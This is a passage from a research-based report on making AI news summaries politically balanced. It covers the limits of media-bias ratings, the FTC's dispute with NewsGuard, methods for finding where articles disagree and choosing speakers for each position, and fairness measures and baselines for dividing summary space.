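|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial review, December 2025 | 6 | −3.57 | −3.57 |
| Blind survey, March/April 2026 | 381 | −6.57 | −5.07 |
| Blind survey, May 2026 | 576 | −1.60 | −3.91 |

Each overall score is the simple average of the results up to that point. The two surveys were only a month or two apart, but their results differ by almost five points. Each survey had hundreds of raters, so chance differences among them probably explain little of this gap. The choice of articles may explain more, and so may the scale. AllSides' published scale ends at −6, so the −6.57 result is either an error or a score on a different scale, which AllSides seems to have averaged with the rest without adjusting it.

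The May survey also shows that an outlet's average rating can hide disagreement among readers. People on the left and in the center rated The Bulwark's content Center, those who lean right rated it Lean Left, and those on the right rated it Left. This disagreement matters as much to a summarizer as the average does, because readers on the right would probably not accept The Bulwark as neutral, even though readers on the left might.

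Ratings can also go out of date. AllSides has moved CNN's website from Center to Lean Left since 2017, with a period at Left from 2020 to 2022. It moved Fox News from Right to Lean Right in 2017 and back to Right in 2021. Some of these changes surely reflect changes in coverage, and others may reflect which articles the reviewers read. Even a rating that looks current can rest on old articles. Several articles behind Ad Fontes' score for The Bulwark concern events of 2022 and 2023, such as John Fetterman's Senate campaign and Joe Biden's visit to Ireland.

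### Criticism from scholars

Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) make some of the same complaints in *The Media Bias Detector*. They object that commercial ratings are static, cover each publisher as a whole and use a single dimension, so the ratings can't show how an outlet's slant differs between topics or changes over time.

Their alternative is to have a language model rate each article without knowing who published it. Several times a day, their system collects the most prominent articles from the homepages of major news sites (21 sites by September 2026). GPT-4o or a similar model then describes each article's lean and scores it from −5 to +5 based on how closely it matches the views and concerns of Democrats or Republicans. When the model rated 50 articles five times each, the scores from different runs had an average correlation of 0.99. Human raters also substantially agreed with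 the model.

The researchers rated headlines separately and found that they often lean more Republican than the articles under them. A summarizer that chooses articles by headline alone could therefore misjudge the articles' slant.

Rating each article shows the variation that an outlet's rating hides, but it keeps the single scale. GPT-4o tends to label an article Democratic-leaning if it supports a social justice movement, even if it mentions neither party. It might likewise label a conservative's attack on Trump Democratic-leaning, which would repeat the problem with The Bulwark at the article level. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect false equivalence within an article. They avoid giving articles or publishers a "bias score" because there is no agreed unbiased article to compare them with.

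Kelly McBride, a journalism ethics expert at the Poynter Institute, told Poynter that the quality of an outlet's reporting, writing and editing matters more than its bias, and that relying too much on a chart could give people false confidence in an outlet. She said she could think of a massive failure at almost every organization on the Ad Fontes chart. She also said that rating local news for bias makes little sense, because local outlets respond to communities with different politics.

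Tim Groeling, who studies communication at the University of California, Los Angeles, imagined platforms using bias ratings in the algorithms that decide what people read. He thought this could lead people to a wider range of news, but he feared the power it would give platforms. His concern applies at least as strongly to AI summaries. People can see where a bias chart puts an outlet and disagree, but they usually don't know when a rating has affected a summary.

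McBride and Groeling both praised the methods that AllSides and Ad Fontes describe. Otero answers the general criticism by saying that a chart must give up some nuance to be useful as a shortcut. She also takes complaints from both left and right as a sign that her chart works. That argument is weak, because a rater who made large errors in both directions would also get complaints from both sides.

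### The dispute over NewsGuard

NewsGuard, which rates outlets' reliability, has faced the most serious political attack on any rater. In a November 2024 letter to technology companies, Brendan Carr, now chair of the Federal Communications Commission, accused it of belonging to a "censorship cartel". The same month, Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused it of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. He later said it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass".

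The dispute is largely about money, because advertisers use NewsGuard's scores to decide which websites to avoid, and a low score can cost an outlet revenue. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), a commentary that sides strongly with NewsGuard, traces the FTC's action to a complaint from the conservative outlet Newsmax. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same public, apolitical criteria to every outlet, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticized or sued it over low scores.

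U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in May 2025, the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records about its ratings, methods and communications going back to 2018. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages, but the agency wanted more. The FTC also approved a merger between the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic on terms that effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard's services.

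NewsGuard sued the FTC on February 6, 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its journalism in violation of the First Amendment. The FTC called its inquiry an antitrust investigation into collusion in digital advertising. The FTC argued that NewsGuard couldn't show retaliation and had misrepresented Ferguson's remarks, according to *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026).

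In April 2026, the FTC withdrew its demand for records, saying it no longer needed them because it had settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement stops them from directing advertisers' money according to views about an outlet's accuracy or journalistic standards, unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* treats the withdrawal as a victory for free speech. NewsGuard sees it differently, because the settlement extended the restrictions on its potential customers from one large advertising group to four.

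Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges also questioned its lawyer about harm at an October 2026 hearing. The court had apparently not ruled by early December. In a similar case, the liberal watchdog Media Matters won an order blocking an FTC investigation, and U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025) reports that an appeals court upheld the order in October 2025.

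To test whether NewsGuard treats conservative outlets fairly, people of different politics could apply its criteria to the same articles and corrections with the outlets' names removed. If they gave conservative outlets clearly higher scores than NewsGuard does, Ferguson's accusation would have much stronger support. The lawsuit's outcome won't show whether the ratings are fair, because the case is about the FTC's powers. A gap between the average scores of left-wing and right-wing outlets wouldn't show it either, since it could come from biased raters or real differences in accuracy.

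The FTC's orders restrict advertising companies, so an AI developer can still use NewsGuard's scores. But a developer that requires outlets to meet one rater's standard to appear in its summaries gets drawn into the political dispute over that rater, and officials have already written to technology companies about NewsGuard. The developer would be safer publishing its own criteria for excluding an outlet and using several raters' scores as evidence.

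### What ratings can still do

Ratings are more useful for detecting that a whole set of sources is lopsided than for choosing one outlet to represent each side. Suppose each label has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. If a summary uses one "left" and one "right" outlet, the chance that both labels are right is only 64%. If it uses eight outlets, all labeled left, the chance that at least five actually lean left is 94%. Real errors aren't fully independent, because raters may share a mistaken idea of where the center is, but a few wrong labels still matter much less in a larger set.

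This use also relies on what ratings do best, which is ordering outlets from left to right. Budak and colleagues found only small differences between mainstream outlets, but the order largely matched earlier research and stayed about the same when they looked only at news. Ratings can therefore show fairly reliably that a set of outlets comes from one end of the spectrum, even if they can't show exactly how far left or right each one is. Over thousands of summaries, they can also reveal a persistent tilt, as they did in Yang's audit of AI search.

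If every article on the wage bill comes from left-leaning outlets, there is good reason to suspect that something is missing. An even mix of labels is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because *The Guardian* and The Bulwark would once have passed as a balanced pair on a dispute about Trump. When the set is lopsided, the system should therefore search the outlets it missed and read the new articles to see whether any contains a position that the first set lacked.

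## Identifying the positions and choosing who states them

A summary system can identify the questions people disagree on, list the answers they give, and look for the best source for each, instead of matching outlets by political lean.

### Finding where articles disagree

Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) developed an early version of this method in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*. They used it to build DiverseSumm, a test of how well models summarize articles that differ on the same event. They gathered stories from Google News, mostly from March 2023. For each story, GPT-3.5 read several articles and wrote 20 questions, then looked for answers in every article. Another model grouped answers with similar meanings. The researchers kept a question only if at least 30% of the articles answered it and the answers differed. Human annotators then checked the results.

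In a trial on ten stories, only 10 of 200 questions met both conditions when the model had read one article per story, while 19 did when it had read several. A model that reads only a union's article on a minimum-wage bill may never ask about the points that restaurant owners dispute.

DiverseSumm contains 245 stories with ten articles each. Its questions drew an average of 3.41 groups of answers, so a summary with room for only two would often leave something out. But different answers are not always rival positions. For example, one answer to a question about the broader implications of insulin prices was that a legal price cap would save lives, and another was that drug companies might not keep putting people before profits. The same person could easily believe both. A system therefore needs to check whether one person could give both answers without contradicting themselves. If so, the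 answers are separate points, and presenting them as two sides would invent a dispute.

Human evaluators judged 96% of the sentences by GPT-4, the best model in the study, faithful to the articles, but its summaries covered only 37% of the answers. Models were less likely to include an answer if few articles contained it, and the more faithful models drew mainly on the first and last articles in the prompt. Today's models are much stronger, but checking a summary only for accuracy still won't reveal a missing position.

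*MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this loss by giving each document its own "speaker", a model that reads only that document. A "moderator" model chooses the relevant speakers for each topic and writes each one a separate question. The speakers answer with points for and against, which the system collects in an outline before it writes the summary. On questions from a debate website, summaries with three topics cited 87% of the documents, compared with 59% when GPT-4 received all the documents at once. Separate reading seems to explain much of the improvement. When the researchers combined the speakers' material in one prompt, the outline had about 12 points per topic instead of 26.

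The MoDS outline records which document a point came from, but not who holds it. In an outline on whether electric cars are beneficial, the system listed the Bush administration's support for removing electric-vehicle quotas as a point against the cars. This tells the reader who opposed the quotas but gives no reason for opposing them. A news system should store the speaker with each point and keep the speaker's reasons separate.

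*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) describes sorting sentences from two accounts of the same news into those that overlap, those that conflict and those found in only one account. This keeps a system from treating an omission as a denial, but ten articles require 45 pairwise comparisons. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) describes choosing key points from all the articles before writing. Because most DiverseSumm stories had three or fewer questions, the researchers had GPT-4o write ten more for each article. These questions can show whether a summary ignored an article, but a question that only one article answers can't reveal a disagreement.

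A model can also find a disagreement and then write as if the sources agree. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), on conflicting accounts of history, reports that ordinary summary prompts encourage models to produce a consensus that doesn't exist. Prompts that required the models to preserve the conflict scored significantly higher for neutrality. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to attribute both versions when articles conflict on an important fact, instead of adopting the one that appears most often. One prompt in *ConflictScore* asks a model both to minimize factual conflicts and to acknowledge conflicting viewpoints, but doesn't specify which instruction matters more.

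### A data center that divides both parties

In Loudoun County, Virginia, two Democrats are on opposite sides of a fight over data centers. According to NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026), county supervisor Juli Briskman has led efforts to slow data center construction. Phyllis Randall, who chairs the county board, defends the centers for their tax revenue, though she calls them a "double-edged sword" for nearby residents. Briskman is challenging Randall in the 2027 primary. A summarizer that looked for one Democrat and one Republican could miss this disagreement.

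Party is a poor way to choose speakers, though it does predict something about people's views. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that in June and July 2026, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their area. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* describes a poll in which 53% of Kamala Harris's voters and 33% of Donald Trump's opposed a data center within three miles of their home. If a system picked a random Democrat to speak against data centers and a random Republican to speak for them, the chance that both held the expected view would be at most 32% on Annenberg's figures (0.69 × 0.46), and lower if some of the Republicans who weren't opposed had no opinion.

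An outlet's lean probably helps even less, because one outlet can report on several groups. A left-leaning newspaper might quote a construction union that wants the jobs and an environmental group that objects to the gas turbines. A right-leaning one might quote a business group that wants the investment and farmers who want to protect their land. If the system takes one article from each, both could easily favor the project.

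Suppose instead that the system starts with the claims. A county board must decide on a permit for one data center, and ten articles claim that the project would lower property taxes, that its turbines would keep neighbors awake, that it would raise household electricity bills, and that officials signed secrecy agreements with the developer. The system groups the claims by the question they answer. Whether electricity bills will rise is a question of fact. Whether officials should sign secrecy agreements is a question about how the county makes decisions, and a supporter of the project may object to them too. The tax and noise claims both bear on whether the board should approve the permit, but they don't contradict each other.

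The system then lists the answers to the main question and tests whether two are enough. One test is to ask how people who hold each position would vote on several realistic proposals.

| Position | Who holds it in this example | Permit as proposed | Permit with limits on noise and household costs | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the project | Republican supervisor, construction union | Yes | Yes | No |
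| Approve it only with limits | Democratic board chair | No | Yes | No |
| Wait for an independent study | Republican farmers, Democratic supervisor | No | No | No |
| Ban data centers | Residents from both parties | No | No | Yes |

Each row has a different pattern of votes, so a summary needs all four positions to describe the dispute correctly. *AutoJourn* (2026) presents a simpler design, which writes one "agree" summary and one "disagree" summary and then merges them. This design would have to label the board chair a supporter or an opponent, and either label would mislead readers about her view. MoDS has the same limitation, because Balepur and colleagues designed it for yes/no questions.

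Real votes can hide the same differences. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, said no to an advisory question on whether the city council should approve data centers for AI. People who hold any of the positions in the last three rows of the table could have voted no, so the result doesn't show that 80% want a ban. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a count of 41 local measures in ten states, in which only one town voted in favor of data centers. Some of these measures banned construction, while others stopped only the facilities already planned.

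A system should also avoid splitting positions too finely. One resident may want a ban because of the noise and another because they fear AI will take people's jobs. They would vote the same way, so they share a position and differ only in their reasons.

The ten articles may also leave out a position. The system can check for this in records of the options officials considered, such as the minutes of the board's meetings or proposed amendments to the permit. If an amendment would move the turbines away from homes and no article mentions it, the system should search for whoever proposed it.

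### Who should speak for a position

After listing the positions, the system has to choose a speaker for each. Four common choices serve different purposes:

| Speaker | Example | Good source for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official representative | The developer's spokesman | What an organization has decided or promised | Other people on the same side may disagree |
| Typical holder | A homeowner who wants lower property taxes | What most people on that side want | May not know the best evidence |
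| Strongest advocate | An economist who has studied the county's budget | The best case for the position | May also hold views that few others share |
| Most quoted voice | An activist known for insulting officials | What has driven the public argument | May be famous for other reasons |

The most quoted speaker is usually a poor default. *Quotatives Indicate Decline in Objectivity in U.S. Political News* (2022) reports that Donald Trump was the most quoted speaker in its collection of articles, and that left-leaning, right-leaning and other outlets differed only slightly in how much they covered each speaker. A system that chose speakers by counting quotations would therefore tend to choose him on many subjects, even when another Republican had a better argument or represented more voters.

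The choice matters because many people already misjudge the other side. Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon (2019) surveyed 2,100 Americans for *The Perception Gap*, a report for More in Common, which works to reduce political division. Democrats and Republicans answered seven questions about their own views and estimated how the other party had answered theirs. On average, they thought 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when only about 30% did. Democrats estimated that 52% of Republicans thought properly controlled immigration could be good for America, but 85% did. Republicans estimated that 48% of Democrats disagreed that most police are bad people, but 85% did.

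The size of this gap depends on the questions. Democrats' estimates of Republicans' views on climate change and on whether Trump is a flawed person were almost exactly right. More in Common uses "extreme" to mean views that the other party would consider extreme, not views that are extreme by an objective standard. People who followed the news "most of the time" were almost three times as inaccurate as those who followed it "only now and then", but the survey can't show that the news caused their errors, because people with stronger political views may read more of it.

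In *American partisans misperceive the diversity, not the extremity, of other partisans' attitudes*, political scientist Yphtach Lelkes argues that partisans' views of the average opponent look much more distorted than they are, because of a common way of measuring them and inattentive survey participants. But partisans do greatly underestimate how much members of the other party disagree among themselves, and correcting that misperception reduced hostility. If Lelkes is right, replacing an extreme speaker with a moderate one solves only part of the problem. A summary should also show that a party contains more than one position, for example by quoting both Briskman and Randall.

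An experiment gives more direct evidence about the choice of speakers. In *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?*, Levendusky and Malhotra (2015) randomly assigned 1,587 Americans to read an article that described voters as deeply divided, one that described them as moderate, or one about a television program. The first article featured hostile people who refused to compromise. Its readers rated the other party 3.6 points lower on a 100-point scale than readers of the moderate article did, and listed more things they disliked about that party. Their own positions on the issues became slightly less extreme.

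In a follow-up experiment, participants rated how typical the people in the articles were of their parties on a four-point scale. They rated the hostile member of the other party 1.1 points more typical than the moderate one. This large effect suggests that readers treat whoever appears in an article as a fair sample of that side. The hostile people were both more extreme and ruder, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their opinions from the effect of their rudeness. It also tested a whole article about division, while a summary might quote an extreme speaker in only one sentence.

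Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what people see. *Who is the Party?* (2025) found that seeing party members who don't fit the stereotype, rather than ones who do, moderated people's stereotypes of the other party and improved their feelings toward it. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found little evidence that extreme news sites from the other side push readers further away.

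These results don't justify always choosing a moderate. If most people on one side of the data center fight want a ban, quoting only someone who wants limits on noise would mislead readers too. A better method is to find out what most people on a side want, using a poll or the demands of several groups, and then find the strongest advocate for that. An activist who opposes the data center because AI could wipe out humanity should not be the only speaker for neighbors who mainly worry about losing sleep to the noise. If an extreme speaker is part of the news, for example because he threatened a supervisor, the summary should report that without presenting him as the spokesman for everyone on his side.

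An official representative is useful for facts that only the organization can supply, such as how much the developer has promised to pay for new power lines. But the developer's spokesman is a poor substitute for a homeowner who supports the same permit because she wants lower taxes. The company has a financial interest that the homeowner doesn't share.

### Letting each side state its own case

An article can mention a position without giving its supporters a fair hearing. Suppose the only description of the pro-permit side comes from a residents' group that says its opponents "want to sell the county to Big Tech". A system that extracts claims may mark the pro-permit position as covered, even though the article quotes nobody who holds it.

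Some evidence supports going to the other side's own outlets. PsyPost's *Researchers identify a simple way to soften deep political divides* reports that Democrats who read or watched more conservative news had less extreme ideas of how much Republicans disliked them. This is a correlation, and Democrats who already think better of Republicans may be more willing to follow conservative news. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of research on partisan hostility, reports that people overestimate how much the other party dislikes them and how many of its members would use political violence. Descriptions of a side by its opponents are likely to contain such errors.

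The system should therefore require at least one source in which a person who holds the position explains it, such as a column, an interview or testimony at a public hearing. A short quotation in an opponent's article isn't enough, because the opponent chose it, but the system can use it to find the full statement. It can then compare its own sentence about the position with that statement to check whether the speaker would accept it as accurate. The same check applies to labels. Residents who oppose the permit may call themselves a neighborhood association, while the developer calls them "NIMBYs" (people who reject any project near their homes).

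### When to use the primary document

For some claims, the best source is the ruling, bill, speech or dataset itself. *QUOTUS* (2015) matched quotations in news articles to passages in presidential speeches, recorded which outlets quoted which passages, and showed how coverage can differ even when outlets quote accurately. A system that relies on two articles about a speech gets only the parts their editors selected. If it reads the full speech, it can check whether both articles left out the president's main argument.

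Primary documents are most useful for establishing what someone said, decided or measured. The text of the wage bill shows when the $20 minimum would take effect and which employers are exempt. A court's opinion shows whether the judges struck down a law or only sent the case back to a lower court. The exact ballot question in the Joliet data center vote shows what voters rejected.

A system needs the original questionnaires to explain why two polls' percentages differ. On its own, Annenberg's headline finding that opposition to data centers "crosses party lines" gives a different impression from the Washington Examiner's headline that Democrats lead it. Both are accurate, since both polls found considerable opposition among Republicans and more among Democrats. But one poll asked about data centers in people's area, and the other asked about a distance of three miles. One also reported results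 for party members, and the other for people who had voted for each presidential candidate.

A primary document is weaker evidence of what will happen. A bill may state that it will reduce poverty because its authors hope it will, and a developer may predict thousands of jobs in a permit application. For such claims, the system needs an independent analysis or good reporting. Journalists may also know facts that a document omits, such as that the developer broke a similar promise in another county. The system should usually use the document for what it states and the coverage for what that means or whether it is true. It should also read enough of a long document to avoid presenting a footnote or a dissenting judge's argument as the main conclusion.

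### What to tell readers about a source

The summary should identify the speaker, what they have at stake and which position they represent, because a link and an outlet's name often don't tell readers enough to judge a source. "Construction would create 200 jobs, according to the developer" is much more useful than the same claim with only a link to a newspaper. The summary should also disclose if the article is an opinion piece or if a political group owns the website. Chatbots almost never disclosed this in the September 2026 audit of partisan sites.

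Source labels provide some of this information. In May, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension adds scores for cited outlets to ChatGPT and Gemini, with access to a longer description of each outlet. In the best test of such labels, they had little effect on the average user, though the test took place before chatbots were common.

*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) describes that test. The researchers offered randomly chosen participants an incentive to install the NewsGuard extension, which put a green shield beside reliable outlets and a red one beside unreliable outlets in their search results and social media feeds. The surveys were completed by 3,337 people, 968 of whom shared data on the websites they visited. Almost everyone offered the incentive installed the extension, and 80% still had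 it running near the end.

After about three weeks, the labels had not measurably shifted people's reading from unreliable to reliable outlets, reduced their belief in false stories or changed their trust in the media. The study was large enough to detect even small average effects. One likely reason is that more than 65% of the participants with web data had not visited any unreliable sites in the weeks before the experiment, so the labels had little to change.

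The labels may have helped the tenth of participants who had been reading the least reliable outlets. The average reliability score of the news they read rose by 5.4% while the extension was active and by 8.6% in the two weeks after its free version ended. NewsGuard emphasizes this finding. Aslett and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, because they decided to examine this group only after seeing no average effect.

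Labels could work better or worse in a chatbot than in search results. A person looking at search results can avoid a red shield and click on another link, but a person reading an AI summary sees the shield only after the model has used the source. The label may make the reader doubt a sentence, but it can't supply the position that a better source would have added. But a chatbot may also cite outlets that the reader would never have visited, so readers could see more unreliable sources that need labels. The chatbot that NewsGuard (2026) launched in June instead filters outlets in advance and draws on 12,000 publishers.

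Readers learn nothing about the speaker from a label or a filter. If a reliable newspaper quotes a lobbyist for the developer, the shield is green whether or not the summary mentions who pays him. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers judge AI summaries better when the text includes this information. But the words "a lobbyist for the developer" take up little space, and readers see them without installing an extension or clicking a link.

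## Dividing space between the sides

Once a system has found a source for each position in a dispute, it has to decide how much of the summary each position gets. *Fairness for Whom?* (Shandilya, Dash and colleagues, 2021) describes the two rules that research on automatic summaries mostly uses. Under equal shares, every group gets the same amount of space. Under proportional shares, each group gets the same share of the summary as it had of the source material. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats both rules as special cases of a target that the user chooses, so a developer could also set another division, such as 60/40.

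### Why the two rules conflict

Two simple measures show how far a summary is from each rule. The equality gap is the largest share minus the smallest:

Gap = largest share − smallest share

The Wasserstein distance measures how much share must move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into another. If left, center and right are one unit apart, the formula is:

W = |L₁ − L₂| + |(L₁ + C₁) − (L₂ + C₂)|

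Here L₁ and C₁ are the left and center shares of the summary, and L₂ and C₂ are the same shares of the articles.

Suppose a search about the minimum-wage bill returns 7 articles from left-rated outlets, 2 from center outlets and 3 from right-rated ones. The table compares three ways to divide the summary.

| Summary | Left | Center | Right | Equality gap | Distance from the articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
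| Equal thirds | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.333 |
| Same shares as the articles | 58.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 0.417 | 0 |
| Compromise | 46.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 0.200 | 0.133 |

To get from the articles' shares to equal thirds, 16.7% of the space has to move one step, from left to center, and 8.3% two steps, from left to right. The total is 0.167 + 2 × 0.083, or 0.333. A summary could score 0 on both measures only if the articles were evenly split.

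The compromise in the last row is based on a test from Zhang and colleagues, under which a summary is unfair if any group gets less than a set fraction of its share of the source material. They suggest a fraction of at least 80% for the opinions of two political parties. The left's share of the articles is 58.3%, so it needs at least 46.7% of the summary. Giving it exactly that much and splitting the rest evenly cuts the equality gap by more than half. But 80% is only a convention, and a different threshold would allow a different compromise.

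These measures are harder to apply to real summaries than to invented ones. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) uses a language model to label each sentence of a summary as left, center or right, and calculates the equality gap from the labels. For the Wasserstein distance, it runs the same model on the whole summary and treats the model's confidence in each label as that side's share. Confidence is a poor substitute for a share, because 60% confidence that a text leans left doesn't mean that 60% of the text does. The articles' shares also come from AllSides' ratings of their outlets, while the summary's come from its text, so even a summary that reproduced all the articles in full could appear to differ from them.

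Dividing the summary into equal thirds also reserves one for the center, which isn't a side in the dispute. It makes more sense to divide the space between positions, such as passing the bill, rejecting it, or passing it with a lower minimum wage. Shandilya and colleagues found some support for this when they asked six people to judge the fairness of summaries of tweets. The judgments sometimes followed the groups the tweets came from and sometimes the opinions in them.

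Giving each position equal space can still favor one side if the system splits that side into several positions. If it lists one position for the bill and one against, each gets half the space. If it divides the opponents into those who fear job losses and those who fear higher prices, the opponents get two-thirds in total. This is another reason to treat people who would vote the same way as holding one position.

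A summary can partly avoid the conflict between the rules by stating proportions in words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, point out that language models can use words such as "most" and "a few" to show how much of the source material a sentence reflects. The summary can give each position the space it needs to be understood, however few people hold it, and add that, for example, six in ten voters support the bill.

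### One agency report in five newspapers

Suppose 5 of the 12 articles, 4 from left-rated outlets and 1 from a right-rated one, reprint the same report from a center-rated news agency. If the system counts that report once, under the agency's rating, the pool becomes 3 left, 3 center and 2 right, and its equality gap falls from 0.417 to 0.125. The summary that matched the shares of the original 12 articles seemed perfectly proportional only because the system had counted one report five times. It is now 0.208 away from the pool, while the summary in equal thirds is 0.125 away.

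Such copying is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, matched 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because they searched only about 28% of the full collection, which left out the matches for many copies. Of the 150 matched pairs they classified, 52 shared an agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 22 shared other licensed material. Another 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages. A system that looks only for agency stories will therefore miss many copies.

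Language models can treat copies of one report as independent confirmation. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which was not a statistically significant increase, but the model accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. When a note explained that the identical reports were reprints of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims. It also rejected true claims with the same note, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the three reports as one.

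Removing the copies before the model reads them had a smaller downside. In a simulated stream of news, showing the models one report from each group of copies reduced the share of copied lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points.

This works only if the system can recognize the copies. Text matching found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. Comparing the names, numbers and quotations in two articles caught 81 to 91% of the reworded versions and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17% of the pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

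Journalists routinely rewrite agency material. *Rewrite the News* (2026) describes how Slovenia's national news agency, STA, which has few reporters abroad, builds its foreign stories from several other agencies' reports. Articles from ten countries about a distant conflict could therefore rest on the work of two or three agencies. A system can reduce this problem by recording where each claim in an article comes from. If a local newspaper adds an interview with a café owner to an agency report on the wage bill, the system should keep the interview as a separate source and merge the rest with other copies of the agency report.

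Whether to count copies also depends on the purpose. If a developer wants to know how widely a report spread, it matters that five newspapers printed it. But the extra copies add no evidence that the report is correct and no new argument for either side.

### Measuring what a summary covers

Articles can also repeat one another without copying. Suppose supporters of the wage bill write seven articles that all make the same two arguments, while opponents write three that make four arguments between them. A summary with proportional shares would have to repeat the supporters' points or leave out some of the opponents'. Li and colleagues raise this objection with an example about product reviews and propose a measure called Equal Coverage that avoids it.

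To calculate Equal Coverage, they first have GPT-3.5 split the summary into simple statements. A second model then estimates how likely it is that each article supports each statement. An article's coverage is its average across all the statements, so one statement can cover many articles that make the same point. The measure compares each group's average coverage with the average for all articles:

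EC = (|p − p₁| + |p − p₂| + … + |p − pₖ|) / k

Here k is the number of groups, p₁ to pₖ are their average coverages, and p is the average for all articles. A score of 0 means the summary covers every group equally well. Suppose the 7 left-rated articles support three of a summary's four statements on average, the 2 center articles support two, and the 3 right-rated articles support one. The group averages are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the overall average is 0.583. The score is (0.167 + 0.083 + 0.333) / 3, or 0.194.

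Li and colleagues add a second measure, Coverage Parity, for a whole set of summaries. It averages each group's differences from the overall coverage before dropping the plus and minus signs. If half the summaries favor the left and half favor the right by the same amount, the differences cancel out and the score is 0. If most summaries favor the left, the differences don't cancel out. A developer needs both measures, because a system with no overall tilt can still give each reader a lopsided summary.

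To test Equal Coverage, the researchers chose 25 summaries on which it disagreed with a measure of proportional shares. Human judgments matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and the other measure in 8. The summaries covered product reviews, partly because untrained people can tell positive from negative more easily than left from right. The result is therefore weaker evidence about political news.

A summary can also get a perfect score without containing any argument. If it says only that the senate will vote on Tuesday on a $20 minimum wage, every article supports it, and all groups have equal coverage. The measure may also treat an article as well covered even if the summary omits the article's own argument. For example, an article that quotes the opponents only to mock them still supports the attributed statement "Opponents say the bill would eliminate jobs". A developer should therefore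 apply the measure to statements about disputed points and check separately that each side's reasons appear.

### Choosing a baseline

Proportional shares also require a baseline. The articles that a search returned are only one possibility.

| Baseline | What it assumes | Who could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Published coverage | Outlets give each position the attention it deserves | Groups that publish large numbers of articles |
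| Public opinion | Popular positions deserve more space | Whoever commissions polls and words the questions |
| Seats in parliament | Parties stand for positions, and elections show how much support each has | Whoever draws the electoral districts |
| Expert opinion | Experts can answer the disputed question | Whoever decides who counts as an expert or pays for the research |

Published coverage is the easiest baseline to use because the system already has the articles. But the mix of articles can change with the size of the story. In Huang, Maab and Yamagishi's collection of articles on 181 events, events with three articles had similar numbers from the left, center and right, while the extra articles on events with six or more came mostly from the left. Under this baseline, summaries would lean further left on bigger stories, even if the public was just as divided on them. A political group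 can also change the baseline by publishing more, as networks of partisan sites did before the 2026 midterms.

A poll avoids that problem but, like the Joliet vote on data centers, measures support only for the answers it offers. A local dispute may have no poll at all. Seats in parliament are public record, but a party's share of seats can differ greatly from its share of the vote. A party with 15% of the vote everywhere may win almost no seats if each district elects only its leading candidate. Seats are also little help with disputes within parties, such as the one over data centers in Virginia.

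British elections show how contentious dividing coverage can be. Ofcom (2025), the UK's communications regulator, considers past election results and current polls, with more weight on past results. This makes the baseline harder to manipulate but favors established parties. The Independent reports that Nigel Farage accused Ofcom of election interference and said its rules would give his party, Reform UK, only 8% of the coverage. The rule the newspaper quotes contains no percentage and also requires broadcasters to consider parties with significant views.

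Voters don't agree on a baseline either. In a poll described by PoliticsHome, the most popular factor was whether a party does or says something broadcasters consider important, but only 25% chose it. Another 20% chose trends in opinion polls. Support for equal airtime also depended on the wording of the question. Among Liberal Democrat voters, 65% supported it when the question named no parties and 47% when it named theirs.

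In its guidance for by-elections in July and August 2026, Ofcom (2026) says that parties must get the appropriate level of coverage across an election period, so a broadcaster can make up for a one-sided report the next day. But a reader may ask a chatbot about the wage bill only once, so each summary has to be fair by itself.

Expert opinion is a good baseline for factual questions but a poor one for questions about values. Economists can estimate how many jobs the wage bill would eliminate, but they have no special authority on whether higher pay for 400,000 workers is worth the loss of 15,000 jobs. A summary of the bill therefore needs at least two baselines. It should divide the space on job estimates according to the evidence, as due weight requires, and the space on whether to pass the bill either equally or according to some measure of public support.

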